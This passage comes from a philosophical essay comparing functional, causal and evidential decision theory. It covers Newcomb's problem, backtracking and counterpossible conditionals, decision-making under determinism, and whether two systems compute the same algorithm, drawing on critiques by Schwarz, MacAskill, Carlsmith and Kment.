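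Lewis would not have granted even the weak ability in this case. He was a two-boxer, and on his account of counterfactuals, which Kment summarises, if someone had acted differently, the past would have been the same until the act or shortly before it. A tiny "miracle" would then have led to the act, and the laws of nature would have held afterwards. So if Fiona had taken both boxes on Friday, her disposition on Monday and the forecast would have been the same. Lewis's theory therefore implies that the counterfactual claim is false, even though his distinction shows that it is coherent.

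Lewis was writing about free will and did not need to say whether the weak ability should count when one is deciding what to do. *Counterfactual Decision Theory* defends the view that an agent should evaluate an act by what would be true if she performed it, whether or not the act would cause it. On this view, in a deterministic world, either the past or the laws depend counterfactually on what the agent does, although she cannot cause either to be different. If that is right, dependence without causation can matter to a decision. The remaining question is whether the contents of box B depend on Fiona's act in this way.

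### Taking an empty box

Schwarz thinks present choices plainly do not settle past dispositions. He asks the reader to consider a normal box that is in fact empty. Nothing the agent does can affect its contents, and the predictor, who has been wrong before, could be wrong again. Schwarz says that if the agent took only this box, then by "the normal rules of English" she would come away with an empty box.

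On his reading, Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she would get a million. He points out that this is a claim about when a certain English sentence is true, so observing that one-boxers tend to end up rich does not help. That pattern holds across many people and boxes, but the sentence is about this particular box, which is empty.

He also accuses them of switching between two suppositions. In much of their paper they seem to evaluate an act by asking what would happen if the agent performed it, but elsewhere they ask what would happen if FDT recommended it. If they mean the first, then FDT is only a special case of CDT as Robert Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper, Jordan Howard Sobel and Joyce understand it, since all of them evaluate an act by what would be the case if the agent chose it. The disagreement would then be about which conditionals are true, and they would need an argument for the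 surprising conditionals they accept.

Schwarz thinks defenders of functional decision theory cannot consistently claim that Fiona, an agent who follows the theory, pictures what would happen if she refused a blackmailer. She pictures a world in which the blackmailer never wrote to her, and in that world she does not refuse anyone. But it is trivially true that if she were to refuse, she would refuse, so the world she pictures cannot be what would happen if she did.

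He recommends that they drop every claim about what would happen if the agent acted differently, and instead say that she should evaluate an act by supposing that FDT outputs it for the problem at hand. This would remove the conflict with ordinary English, which doesn't settle what would be the case if a mathematical function had a different output. It would also remove the claim that Fiona's choice settles her past disposition, at least as most people would understand it. She would now vary the answer that a general theory gives, rather than her choice on Friday.

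Schwarz also asks why the agent in functional decision theory does not suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem. That is an ordinary supposition, because there are possible agents of both kinds, and it concerns the disposition that the predictor examined. An agent who used it would take one box without supposing anything mathematically false. But she would be comparing past dispositions directly, so she would not need to say that her choice settles which one she had. A critic could also ask why the value of having had a disposition should decide what she does now.

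His objection succeeds against the way Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes write. It is weaker against the rule in their equation, which sets the output of the function and is not a claim about English. A rule of choice may use a special kind of supposition if there is a good reason to. But its defenders can no longer present that supposition as the obvious meaning of "what would happen if I took one box".

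### Reading a conditional backwards

Schwarz concedes that when the predictor is highly reliable, the sentence can have a "backtracking" reading, as the philosopher Terry Horgan had pointed out, and that on this reading it is true that the agent would get a million.

A backtracking conditional is a claim about how the past would have been different if the present were different. Someone looking at a high barometer reading might naturally say, "If it were reading low, the pressure would have dropped overnight, and we would be in for rain." She reasons back from the reading to its cause and then forward to the weather. She could also say, "If I pushed the needle down, it would still be a fine day." Here she holds the weather fixed and considers only what pushing the needle would cause. In Newcomb's problem, a backtracking reasoner goes back from the act to the disposition that would have led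 to it, then forward to the forecast and the contents of the box.

A conditional can be true on its backtracking reading and still be a poor guide to action. It may be true that if a barometer's needle were lower, rain would be on the way, but pushing the needle down does not bring rain. Someone who always decided by backtracking would refuse to smoke, since it is just as natural to say that if she smoked, she would have had the lesion. Fiona does smoke, so she needs to reason back from her choice to the prediction but not to the lesion. The English conditional gives her no grounds for treating the two differently. She can justify the difference only by claiming that the predictor works out what her function yields and the lesion does not.

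The concession also depends on the predictor's reliability in a way that Fiona's choice does not. Schwarz says that the ordinary reading is much more salient when the predictor is less reliable. Suppose the predictor is right 51% of the time. It would be odd to say that anyone who took one box would get a million. Yet if this slight accuracy comes from modelling Fiona's reasoning, she values taking one box at $510,000 and taking both at $491,000, so she still takes one. The counterfactual claim can be true on Horgan's reading, but FDT gives the same advice in cases where that reading is almost entirely unavailable.

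### A copied program and a second dead bird

Carlsmith argues for control using a twin prisoner's dilemma between computer programs. Someone makes an exact copy of a deterministic program that wants money only for itself, and places the two in simulated rooms with identical inputs, too far apart for any signal to pass between them in time. Each program can send a million dollars to the other or take a thousand for itself.

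The two programs always do the same thing, so either both get a million or both get a thousand. If one writes a sentence on its whiteboard, the same sentence appears on the other's. They couldn't make the whiteboards differ even if offered ten million to do so. Carlsmith concludes that each program has a kind of control over what the other writes.

Carlsmith then considers a copy made in the past. Someone stores the program's state on Monday where nothing can affect it, lets the original run until it chooses on Friday, and then starts the stored copy with the same inputs. The copy makes the same choice. On Monday there was already a fact about what the stored state would lead to, and on Friday the program gets to decide which fact it was, though Carlsmith does not think this changes anything about Monday. He argues that in a deterministic world the future is as fixed as the past, so an agent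 who can decide the future without changing it can perhaps decide the past in the same sense.

The two programs are linked by more than the kind of correlation found in the lesion case. They cannot reason their way out of matching, because any plan one arrives at, the other arrives at too. In the lesion case, a smoker who learned about the lesion might set out to break the pattern, and if enough people did so, it would disappear.

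The link between the two programs' outputs falls short of control by another test. If a technician reached into one room and forced that program's output to "take the thousand", the other program's output would not change. If he rewrote the code before making the copy, both outputs would change. Both outputs therefore depend on the shared code, and neither causes the other. To count this as control, one has to add that a program, when it deliberates, determines what the code yields rather than just producing one more output of it. This is FDT's central idea, and the example makes it attractive but does not prove it.

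The case is also cleaner than Newcomb's problem. Carlsmith thinks, plausibly, that small copying errors or different-coloured hats would leave most of the correlation in place. But the programs were so impressive because their correlation would survive an agent's determined attempts to break it, and nobody has shown this for a human agent and a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

In his notes on Carlsmith's essay, Soares assigns the control to an algorithm that can have earlier instances, not to the person now choosing. This answers the charge of time travel, but it also concedes a point to the critic. If the algorithm has the control, then it settled what Fiona was like on Monday, and Fiona on Friday, who embodies the same algorithm, did not. Whether an algorithm controls the places where it runs is much like the question whether arithmetic controls calculators, and the word "control"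 adds little to either question.

The philosopher John Leslie named this relation in a 1991 paper in *Mind*, "Ensuring Two Bird Deaths with One Throw". According to a reader who recommends the paper in the comments on Schwarz's post, Leslie held that if someone with a perfect clone kills a bird with a stone, they ensure that the clone does the same. Leslie called this "quasi-causation" and applied it to Newcomb's problem.

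"Ensuring" is an accurate word here, because the clone is perfect and so her throw guarantees the clone's. But the clone's throw equally guarantees hers, so the guarantee does not show which of them, if either, controls the other. In a deterministic world with the laws held fixed, anyone who raises her arm also ensures that the universe was never in a state that would have led her to keep it down. If ensuring were enough for control, everyone would constantly control the distant past. Carlsmith would accept something close to that conclusion, but a causal decision theorist will take it as a reason to require more than ensuring.

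### Whether Carl imagines the impossible

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the charge that Fiona is deluded in thinking she controls her decision function's output. She decides by imagining several outputs although the function can have only one, just as Carl, in a deterministic world, decides by imagining several acts although he can perform only one. They claim that any principled objection to her controlling the output applies equally to his controlling the act.

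The comparison works against the objection that Fiona cannot deliberate about an output that is already fixed, but less well against the objection that she cannot make a difference to the forecast. If an outsider forced Carl to take one box, the money he got would change but the forecast would not. Carl can therefore use this test to tell what his act affects, and by this test it does not affect the forecast, whether or not the world is deterministic.

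They also raise their own objection, that CDT has its followers imagine impossible things. Suppose Carl, who follows CDT, has just taken both boxes from a perfect predictor and received $1,000. When asked what would have happened if he had taken only box B, he says he would have left with nothing, which would mean the perfect predictor had made a mistake. In his hypotheticals, they write, such predictors "inexplicably falter exactly when Carl makes his current decision". They say this happens because he changes the act while holding fixed the output of his decision function. They admit that Fiona's hypotheticals also contain impossibilities, but say that hers have the practical advantage of making her rich.

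The paper's best evidence that Carl's way of imagining things can hurt him is a version of Death in Damascus. Death will come for a man tomorrow and has perfectly predicted which city he will be in. The man values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing from Damascus to Aleppo costs $1,000. Fiona sees that Death will be wherever she is, so she stays and saves the $1,000. Carl treats Death's location as independent of his decision, so he wants to flee whenever he expects to stay, and to stay whenever he expects to flee. Under a proposal by Joyce, he stops wavering when he gives himself a 50.05% chance of staying, because both cities then look equally good.

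At that point Carl is offered a truly random coin for $1. Death cannot predict the coin, so letting it decide would give Carl a real 50% chance of living. By the stated payoffs, staying, fleeing and tossing the coin are each worth $499,500 in Carl's hypotheticals. He knows he will die without the coin, but he declines to spend the dollar because he does not use that knowledge when he weighs his options.

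Schwarz rejects the diagnosis and questions the claim that causal decision theorists change the act while keeping the function's output fixed. When he imagines someone taking one box, he imagines that her decision function outputs one-boxing and that she acts on it. Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms all formulated CDT without separating the act from the function's output in this way, and he thinks that even Pearl's interventions plausibly avoid doing so. He also says that most causal decision theorists do not agree that the theory goes wrong in cases like the one with Death, and that he knows of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, gives a bad answer.

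He seems to be right about the ordinary problem, because a 99% reliable predictor does sometimes get a one-boxer wrong. With a perfect predictor or a perfect twin, the scenario that the causal decision theorist imagines is still consistent in itself, but it contradicts the description of the problem. The charge of impossibility therefore applies to the extreme cases, in which the agent is certain that the prediction matches her choice. The problem with the coin is separate and does not depend on a contradiction, because Carl chooses using probabilities that he knows are not the ones he faces.

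### What a determined agent should hold fixed

If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together imply what every agent will do, so they amount to a kind of perfect predictor. *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism* (McNamara, 2024) describes the problem this creates for the classic form of CDT. On the standard theory of counterfactuals, if an agent had chosen differently, either the laws would have been violated or the distant past would have been different. Several philosophers have used this to construct counterexamples to CDT.

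Schwarz's blog post *Decision-making under determinism* gives a simple example. A scientist has strong evidence that some deterministic theory states the fundamental laws. Her colleagues ask her to lower her arm if she thinks the theory is true and raise it if she thinks it is false. She wants her signal to be true, so she ought to lower her arm. Suppose the theory is true and she lowers it. If she had raised it instead, and the distant past had been the same, the theory would have been false, so that signal would also have been true. By this reasoning, she loses nothing by denying a theory she firmly believes.

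The philosopher Arif Ahmed devised a bet that shows the problem in money. In Kment's version, an agent is certain of determinism and must either raise her arm or keep it down. Her payoff depends on what yesterday's state of the universe, together with the actual laws, determined that she would do:

| | Yesterday determined "arm down" | Yesterday determined "arm up" |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | $10 | −$1 |
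| Keep it down | $1 | −$10 |

Carl has no causal influence on yesterday. Let *p* be his probability that yesterday determined "arm down". He values raising his arm at 11*p* − 1 dollars and keeping it down at 11*p* − 10 dollars, so he raises it, whatever *p* is. But if he raises his arm, then yesterday determined that he would, and he loses a dollar. If he keeps it down, he gains a dollar. No one can win the $10 in the table, because that would require raising an arm that yesterday determined would stay down.

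Ahmed and Kment both think she should keep her arm down. The argument for raising it has the same form as the dominance argument for two-boxing, so a causal decision theorist who agrees with them has to find a difference between the two cases.

Joyce and Sobel deny that the agent faces a decision. Each column of the table permits only one act, so in Joyce's view she is working out what is true rather than choosing what to do. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, object that anyone who thinks choice is compatible with determinism already believes that people make real choices when only one act fits the past and the laws. It would be strange if an agent stopped making a choice merely because she had bet on which act that was. Kment adds a case with two bets. The first pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. The second costs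 $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it is false. An agent who is nearly sure of determinism should surely take the first bet. If she ignored the deterministic possibilities because she has no decision to make in them, she would take the second bet to gain the dollar.

Sandgren and Williamson want to keep both CDT and two-boxing. They imagine Simone, who is 99% sure of a hypothesis about the past. If she bets on it, she wins a car worth $10,000 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. She also knows that, if it is true, the laws determine that she will not bet. The bet is worth $9,899.90 by ordinary causal reasoning, but she can only lose by taking it. Sandgren and Williamson accept that, if the hypothesis is true, she would win the car if she bet. But they consider this counterfactual irrelevant, because acting on it would mean hoping for different laws.

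Under their remedy, she excludes, for each act, any outcome she is certain would violate the laws. She then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one and calculates as a causal decision theorist would. The bet is then worth −$10 to Simone, so she refuses it. They argue that the remedy changes nothing in Newcomb's problem, where the agent still takes both boxes, because a mistaken forecast need not violate any law.

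Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that causal decision theory secures two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem. It might fail to do so if the agent were certain that the laws of nature and the past guaranteed a correct forecast. She would then have to rule out "both boxes, and box B is full" and "one box, and box B is empty", which leaves $1,000 for two-boxing and $1,000,000 for one-boxing.

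Kment has a different complaint. In his example, someone tossed a coin yesterday that lands heads 40% of the time. Raising the arm now wins $1 if yesterday determined "arm down" or the coin landed heads. Keeping it down wins $1 if yesterday determined "arm down" and the coin landed tails. Each act can lawfully win or lose, so Sandgren and Williamson's rule strikes out nothing and recommends raising the arm, as CDT does. But someone who raises her arm wins only if the coin landed heads, a 40% chance, while someone who keeps it down wins if the coin landed tails, a 60% chance.

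In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) attribute the scientist's predicament to the standard method of assessing counterfactuals, which lets the laws vary with the act. Kment reports that one of their two proposed repairs holds both the past and the laws fixed, even when together they rule the act out. The agent then evaluates some of her options by considering impossible worlds. Schwarz was right that the classic versions of CDT do without impossible suppositions, but at least one recent version would use them.

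Kment's own rule is that an agent should hold fixed everything she thinks her decision doesn't causally affect, including the past and the laws of nature, and evaluate each act on the assumption that those facts permit it. In the arm case, a past that permits her to raise her arm must have determined that she would raise it, so raising it is worth −$1.

Applied to Newcomb's problem, the rule gives different advice depending on what the agent believes about determinism. If she is certain that the unaffected facts determine her choice, then the only pasts that permit one-boxing are those that led to it, and in 99% of them the predictor foresaw it. She gets Eve's figures, $990,000 and $11,000, and takes one box. If she is certain that those facts leave her choice open, then any past permits either act. The assumption tells her nothing about the box, and she takes both. If she is unsure, the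 value of an act A is a weighted average:

> U(A) = *w* × (evidential value of A, if determined) + (1 − *w*) × (causal value of A, if not determined)

Here *w* is her probability that the unaffected facts determine whether she does A, given that they permit it. The causal part favours two-boxing by $1,000. If the predictor is 99% reliable where the past determines the choice, the evidential part favours one-boxing by $979,000. If *w* is also the same for both acts, one-boxing comes out ahead whenever *w* is above about 0.1%.

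So there is a defensible argument for one-boxing that does not make the past depend on the present choice. Kment's agent does not know which past she has, and she evaluates each act within the pasts that allow it. She does not think that her choice settles her earlier disposition, or that the disposition would have been different had she chosen differently.

The drawback is that the values of her options can jump suddenly. Suppose she thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty, and is certain that the past gave one of the two acts a 99.99% chance without determining it. She values taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000. If she becomes certain that the past determined her choice, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that her probabilities for the contents of the box, given that the past permits each act, jump at the same point, so the jump in values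 is unsurprising. That explains the jump, but it is still hard to believe that a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a random event in her brain should matter so much when the predictor's record is the same either way. Fiona's values don't jump in this way, because they depend on how accurately the predictor models her reasoning, and a little randomness makes the model only a little less accurate.

Fiona also holds different things fixed when she imagines acting otherwise. Lewis lets the laws differ slightly, and a backtracking reasoner lets part of the past differ. Yudkowsky and Soares have Fiona change the output of her function and otherwise keep to the constraints of logic, mathematics, physical law and causation. On the most natural reading, when she imagines taking both boxes, the predictor still examined the same brain on Monday, running the same procedure under the same laws. The procedure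 reaches a different conclusion, and the forecast differs because the predictor worked that conclusion out. Fiona's choice therefore does not settle which brain she had on Monday. If it settles anything about Monday, it settles what that brain was going to conclude. To imagine a different conclusion, she has to suppose that a piece of mathematics is false.

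## Which things depend on the agent's decision function

A counterpossible is a conditional whose "if" part could not have been true, as in "if 2 + 2 were 5". Fiona needs counterpossibles whenever she evaluates an option she will turn down. Her decision function yields "one box" for Newcomb's problem by logical necessity, so to evaluate two-boxing she has to suppose a mathematical falsehood and work out what else would be different.

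Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but they consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about the claim that the twin prime conjecture is false, although either that claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. Fiona also needs only a small part of a general theory. She has to know how one prediction would change if her function had a different output, and people can to some extent notice when somebody is predicting them and think about what follows.

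The comparison with mathematicians is imperfect. A mathematician who supposes that the twin prime conjecture is false is reasoning about an open question, but Fiona is nearly sure what her function yields and has to suppose something she believes is mathematically false. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024), treats the missing theory of counterpossibles as a separate challenge from FDT's counterintuitive advice. The missing theory is the more basic problem, because FDT cannot give any advice without a way to determine which parts of the world change along with the output.

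### What follows from a mathematical falsehood

Schwarz writes that, as far as he knows, "we have no good models for supposing impossible propositions". Mathematicians do suppose impossible things, but usually to refute them. To show that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one, multiply all the primes together and add 1. Dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1, so there must be another prime. They accept everything that follows from the supposition, including the contradiction that refutes it.

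In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. If Fiona applied this rule to "my function yields 'both boxes'", she could conclude that box B would be empty, that it would contain a million dollars, and, in Schwarz's example, that it would contain a round square, so she would have no way to compare her options.

The philosopher William MacAskill reaches a similar result with a different argument in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He tries to imagine the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Because the laws of nature rely on mathematics, either that world has radically different laws, perhaps with no atoms or electrons, or every statement is true in it. Neither kind of world helps an agent decide how many boxes to take.

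Mathematicians sometimes do better than this. Before anyone had proved Fermat's last theorem, they showed that a counterexample to it would produce an elliptic curve with very unusual properties. This was a substantial discovery, even though the theorem turned out to be true. Their proof started from the supposed counterexample and didn't rely on showing that none could exist. Fiona could try to reason in the same way, allowing steps from the supposed output to the prediction but not steps from the definition of her function to its real output.

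But somebody has to specify which steps she may use. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Soares and Benja Fallenstein ask which laws of logic would fail in such a hypothetical and how that would affect other logical statements. They are not sure these questions are meaningful.

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the questions by assuming that the answers are supplied in advance. They first consider an operator, written true(φ), that would revise all of an agent's beliefs to fit a supposed mathematical statement φ. An agent with this operator could work out how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They cannot define the operator, so they instead use the graph that the FDT equation takes as an input. No arrow in this graph runs from the output of Fiona's function to round squares or to the existence of atoms, so she never considers them. This answers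 the objection that anything would follow, but only for someone who already has the right graph.

### Coherent probabilities and Joyce's theorem

Schwarz also doubts that Fiona's probabilities still obey the laws of probability once she supposes something impossible. She presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, because she could not calculate anything if she were unsure whether 0 equals 1. But those axioms entail that her function yields "one box", and she is supposing that it doesn't. She would therefore be certain of the axioms while rejecting something that follows from them, which the laws of probability forbid.

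This matters because Yudkowsky and Soares claim the support of a representation theorem that James Joyce proved in 1999. A representation theorem shows that if a person's preferences meet certain constraints, she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. Decision theorists value such theorems because they derive the rule of maximising expected utility from assumptions that look weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares write expected utility in a form that is meant to cover all three theories:

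> EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) · U(oⱼ)

Here oⱼ is a possible outcome, U(oⱼ) is its utility, and P(a ↪ oⱼ; x) is the probability that oⱼ would occur in the hypothetical where the agent does a after observing x. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, Joyce left the meaning of the hooked arrow open. In EDT it means conditioning, and in CDT it means causal intervention, so FDT can give it a third meaning and keep the theorem.

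Schwarz replies that Joyce did not leave it completely open. The theorem assumes that probabilities stay coherent under a supposition, and that an agent who supposes an act is certain, within that supposition, that she performs it. FDT seems to break the second assumption too, because Fiona evaluates refusing a blackmailer by imagining a world in which she probably isn't blackmailed and so has nobody to refuse.

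A defender could answer the point about certainty by applying the theorem to outputs instead of acts. If Fiona supposes that her function yields "refuse", then it is certain in her hypothetical that it yields "refuse", whatever her body does. Coherence is harder to restore. Fiona's graph for Newcomb's problem has variables for the output, the act, the prediction and the money. Its probabilities are coherent, but only because it has no variables for the arithmetic that entails the output. An agent who also had beliefs about that arithmetic would somehow have to keep them separate from the graph. So the theorem might apply to the worked examples, but nobody has shown that it applies to FDT in general. FDT can do without the theorem, however. Schwarz himself regards a representation theorem as optional and objects mainly because Yudkowsky and Soares say they have one.

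### What else the function would do

Most of the suppositions that philosophers understand well concern particular events, such as a match being struck at noon, but a function's yielding a certain output is not an event at a time or place. Schwarz asks whether supposing a different output for one problem affects the function's outputs for others. Imagine that FDT in fact yields B for one problem and B′ for another. When Fiona supposes that it yields A for the first, may she assume that it still yields B′ for the second? If not, she could choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in an unrelated problem.

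The equation for FDT has a separate variable for each set of inputs, so Fiona can change one output without changing the others. She does this in the smoking lesion calculation, where the output of the version of her with other preferences stays the same.

Yet Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes want several outputs to change together. In one of their examples, getting fit takes a few dozen visits to the gym and is worth $1,000,000 to the agent, while skipping a visit is worth $1,000. Carl always skips, because going today is neither necessary nor sufficient for his going later. Fiona sees that this week's decision is much like next week's, assumes that she will decide both in the same way, and goes. But next week she will be a week older and have different memories, so changing her output for this week has to change her output for slightly different inputs too.

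Fiona would skip the gym if changing one output never affected the others, but she would face the problem Schwarz describes if it always did. Yudkowsky and Soares need a rule between these extremes for how similar two decisions must be to count as one.

### Supposing something possible instead

Fiona might avoid these difficulties by asking what would happen if she made her decisions with a different function, since a different function could have been running in her brain. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this variant and call it FDT′. The agent goes through a list of functions, works out how well she would do with each in place of her own, and does what the best one would do. Her own function, *d*, searches the list but is not on it.

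They reject FDT′ because of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor forecast the output of *d*. If the agent only imagines running a one-boxing function *f* instead, the forecast stays the same and she has no reason to take one box. For the forecast to change, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts *d* predicts as if *d* behaved like *f*. But *d* does not behave like *f*, so she is again supposing a mathematical falsehood.

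This argument assumes that the predictor examined *d* whatever the agent imagines. She could instead imagine that she already had *f* when the predictor examined her. The predictor would then have examined *f* and forecast one-boxing by ordinary causation. The updateless CDT described by MacDermott and colleagues reasons this way, and it takes one box but defects against a twin. So an agent can reach one-boxing without counterpossibles, but she cannot so easily reach cooperation with a twin whose function she did not cause.

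Schwarz's own suggestion, that the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", has the same limit. He does not see why it would matter if the agents who choose A didn't follow FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to assume that Fiona is certain she follows FDT and remains certain of it in all her hypotheticals. Schwarz guesses that they have a reason but notes that they don't give one.

The suggestion leaves open how she should suppose it. If she intervenes, she changes what kind of agent she is and recomputes only the effects of that change. Her twin remains whatever kind he was, so she defects. If she conditions instead, learning that she is the cooperative kind is good evidence that her twin is too, so she cooperates. But learning that she is the kind of agent who smokes is evidence of the lesion, so she refrains from smoking. Neither method gives both of Fiona's answers, which are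 to cooperate and to smoke. That is probably the best reason to accept counterpossibles despite their problems, though it will not persuade anyone who is content to defect or to refrain from smoking.

### Predictors who do not model the agent

Even a perfect account of counterpossibles would not make Fiona take one box in every version of Newcomb's problem. MacAskill points out that a predictor needs only to do better than chance, and can do so without knowing anything about how the agent reasons. She might go by the agent's nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, or by what the agent has done before. Or she might have painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and that the agent will find the box hard to leave behind. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, adds a predictor who checks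 whether the agent had a professor who two-boxed.

None of these predictors runs or represents the agent's algorithm, so Fiona would presumably take both boxes, as she would if the forecast depended only on her age or grades. MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this. If so, FDT would recommend two-boxing in most instances of the problem that was supposed to motivate it.

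Several readers who replied below MacAskill's critique accept that Fiona would take both boxes and think she would be right to. If the predictor puts a million dollars in the box for every Scot and for nobody English, an Englishwoman who takes one box gets nothing, because that box is empty whatever she chooses. One reader observes that Eve, an evidential decision theorist, might also take both boxes here, because once she takes her own nationality into account, she learns nothing more about the box from her choice.

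So the nationality example is weaker than it first appears. MacAskill's point still holds if the predictor relies on something the agent doesn't know about herself, such as an undetected gene. Eve then takes one box and Fiona takes both. But this is the smoking lesion problem with money in place of cancer, and people who think smoking is rational in that problem have little reason to object to Fiona's choice.

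MacAskill anticipated that defenders might accept two-boxing in such cases, since the researcher Abram Demski had suggested it in comments on his draft. He replies that the attraction of one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor used a simulation or some other method. This is probably true of people who take one box simply because one-boxers get rich. His reply is less damaging to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose stated aim was to respond to predictors and ignore lesions, not to take one box wherever a correlation favours it.

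Demski also questions whether nationality is always irrelevant. In his example, the agent is Scottish, and 10% of Scots read a fairy tale as children that has something to do with why she takes both boxes. In the hypothetical where she takes one box, those readers might too, which would slightly change the statistics behind the forecast. He concedes that a change of 10% may be too small to affect the forecast. The example also makes FDT's advice harder to determine, because the equation doesn't specify whether the agent's function has any bearing on the other readers.

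An imperfect model raises the same question. *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* supposes that the predictor runs an algorithm that reliably matches the agent's choice but differs from her own. It argues that there is clearly no fact of the matter about whether the predictor's algorithm would yield "both boxes" if hers, impossibly, did, so FDT gives no advice unless the simulation is exact. That conclusion is too strong, because two calculators of different designs can work out the same sum, and a predictor can work out what a function yields by a shorter route than running it. The objection is much stronger when the predictor uses a rough model that happens to give the right answer for this agent, or when the agent's opponent is her brother rather than her copy.

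### From a lesion to a predictor

Fiona responds to predictors and ignores lesions, but MacAskill argues that there is no sharp line between the two. He imagines a physical process S that tends to make people take one box and also, by a separate route, tends to put money in box B. Fiona treats S like a lesion and takes both boxes. If the money instead arrives because another agent looks at S, sees that it will make somebody take one box, and fills that person's box, MacAskill expects defenders of FDT to recommend one-boxing. He finds it arbitrary that adding an agent to the chain should change the recommendation.

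There are many cases in between. The extra agent might understand only part of what he is doing, or none of it. S might gradually become more complicated until it resembles someone making predictions. At some point a tiny physical change would switch Fiona's advice from taking two boxes to taking one.

A MIRI employee who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus* replied below the critique that the extra agent need not change anything. S comes before Fiona's decision, and she takes one box only if she thinks S depends logically on what she decides. Someone who reads S as a marker does no more than a doctor who reads a scan for a lesion. On this view, the second story differs from the first only if the agent in the middle also works out what Fiona's decision function yields.

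Another reply is that good advice often changes suddenly. If one hotel's price rises by a penny at a time, a traveller should at some point switch to the other hotel. Demski adds that CDT's advice can also change suddenly. Two problems can have the same statistics but different causal structures. If a coin determines which structure is real, a small change in the coin's bias can reverse what CDT recommends.

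The hotel comparison works only if the values of Fiona's options change gradually, as hotel prices do. Sometimes they do. Let λ be the chance that whoever filled the box modelled her reasoning with 99% accuracy, and suppose that otherwise the contents have nothing to do with it. Then:

> Value of one box − value of both boxes = λ × $980,000 − $1,000

Her choice switches when λ passes about 0.1%, where the two options are worth the same. A small change in λ near that point leaves her hardly any worse off, so the switch is no more troubling than changing hotels.

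But each of MacAskill's intermediate cases contains one process that is somewhat like a predictor, not a lottery between a full predictor and a lesion. If dependence comes in degrees, Fiona could use the degree much as she uses λ. If it is all or nothing, one small physical change moves her from preferring two boxes by $1,000 to preferring one box by $979,000. Yudkowsky and Soares allow a predictor's errors to weaken the dependence, but they don't explain how to measure a partial resemblance between two ways of reasoning.

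### When two systems compute the same function

Fiona could use λ as her degree of belief that the process was running her algorithm. MacAskill doubts that there is any fact for such a belief to be about. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that is identical except that it displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one would not. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then reverses the sign, so the two are running different algorithms. If the sign has the opposite meaning abroad, they are running the same algorithm in different notation. MacAskill thinks the calculators are just two physical processes, and that no deeper fact decides between these descriptions. If he is right, there is no fact about whether a predictor ran Fiona's algorithm, even if the predictor simulated her.

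A reader replied to MacAskill that the two calculators are plainly isomorphic, meaning that each state of one corresponds to a state of the other. If a simulation of Fiona outputs *deux boîtes* when she outputs "two boxes", she only needs to know that the outputs go together, which doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the words.

A defender can make this more precise by having the agent derive her twin's choice step by step. Suppose that two programs face each other in a prisoner's dilemma. One sits in a red room and the other in a blue room. They run the same decision procedure, but in programming languages that differ only in swapping the roles of capital and small letters. The program in the red room could reason as follows:

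1. Suppose that my procedure yields "cooperate" when I am in a red room and my twin is in a blue one.
2. Nothing in the procedure treats red differently from blue. If I swap the two words throughout a record of the computation, I get a valid record for my twin's situation, which also ends in "cooperate".
3. Translating a program from one language into the other never changes its behaviour.
4. So if I cooperate, my twin cooperates, and by the same reasoning, if I defect, he defects.

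The program then cooperates. The argument requires the agent to know a great deal about both programs, but it doesn't require statistics about how often such programs agree or a decision about whether they are "really" running the same algorithm. It fails if the procedure treats red specially, and it is little help with a twin who thinks in roughly but not exactly the same way.

MacAskill also worries that too many things might count as running the same algorithm. On most accounts of physical computation, a system runs an algorithm if some mapping takes its physical states to the algorithm's states, and a complicated system allows many mappings. Part of the US economy might match Fiona's algorithm under one of these mappings. She would then have to imagine a different economy when she considers two-boxing, even though that difference should have no bearing on her choice.

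David Chalmers worked out a stricter account in the 1990s, in response to Hilary Putnam's argument that every ordinary physical system runs every finite automaton. On Chalmers's account, a system runs a computation only if its parts correspond to the parts of the computation and it would still have changed state as the computation requires if it had been in other states or received other inputs. Matching the states it happened to pass through to the steps of the computation is not enough. By this standard, a rock does not run a chess program, and an economy is very unlikely to run Fiona's decision function by chance.

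Chalmers's account fits the calculators quite well. They have the same causal organisation apart from the final sign, so both implement a common structure under a suitable relabelling. But the account also allows one system to implement several computations at once, so it does not identify a single algorithm that Fiona is running. She would still have to decide which computation's output she is choosing.

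Demski agrees that a successful account should not make the US economy depend on Fiona's choice. He thinks he needs facts about which computations occur for reasons beyond decision theory, because he thinks whether an organism is suffering depends on them. Other people need these facts too, at least if they hold a computational theory of mind, but this does not supply the account.

*Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* describes another puzzle, about whether two agents share an algorithm. The agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who has been psychologically identical to her until now. He defects, so she should defect too. But if she defects, they have acted alike and seem to share an algorithm, so she should cooperate. If she cooperates, they have acted differently and seem not to share one, so she should defect.

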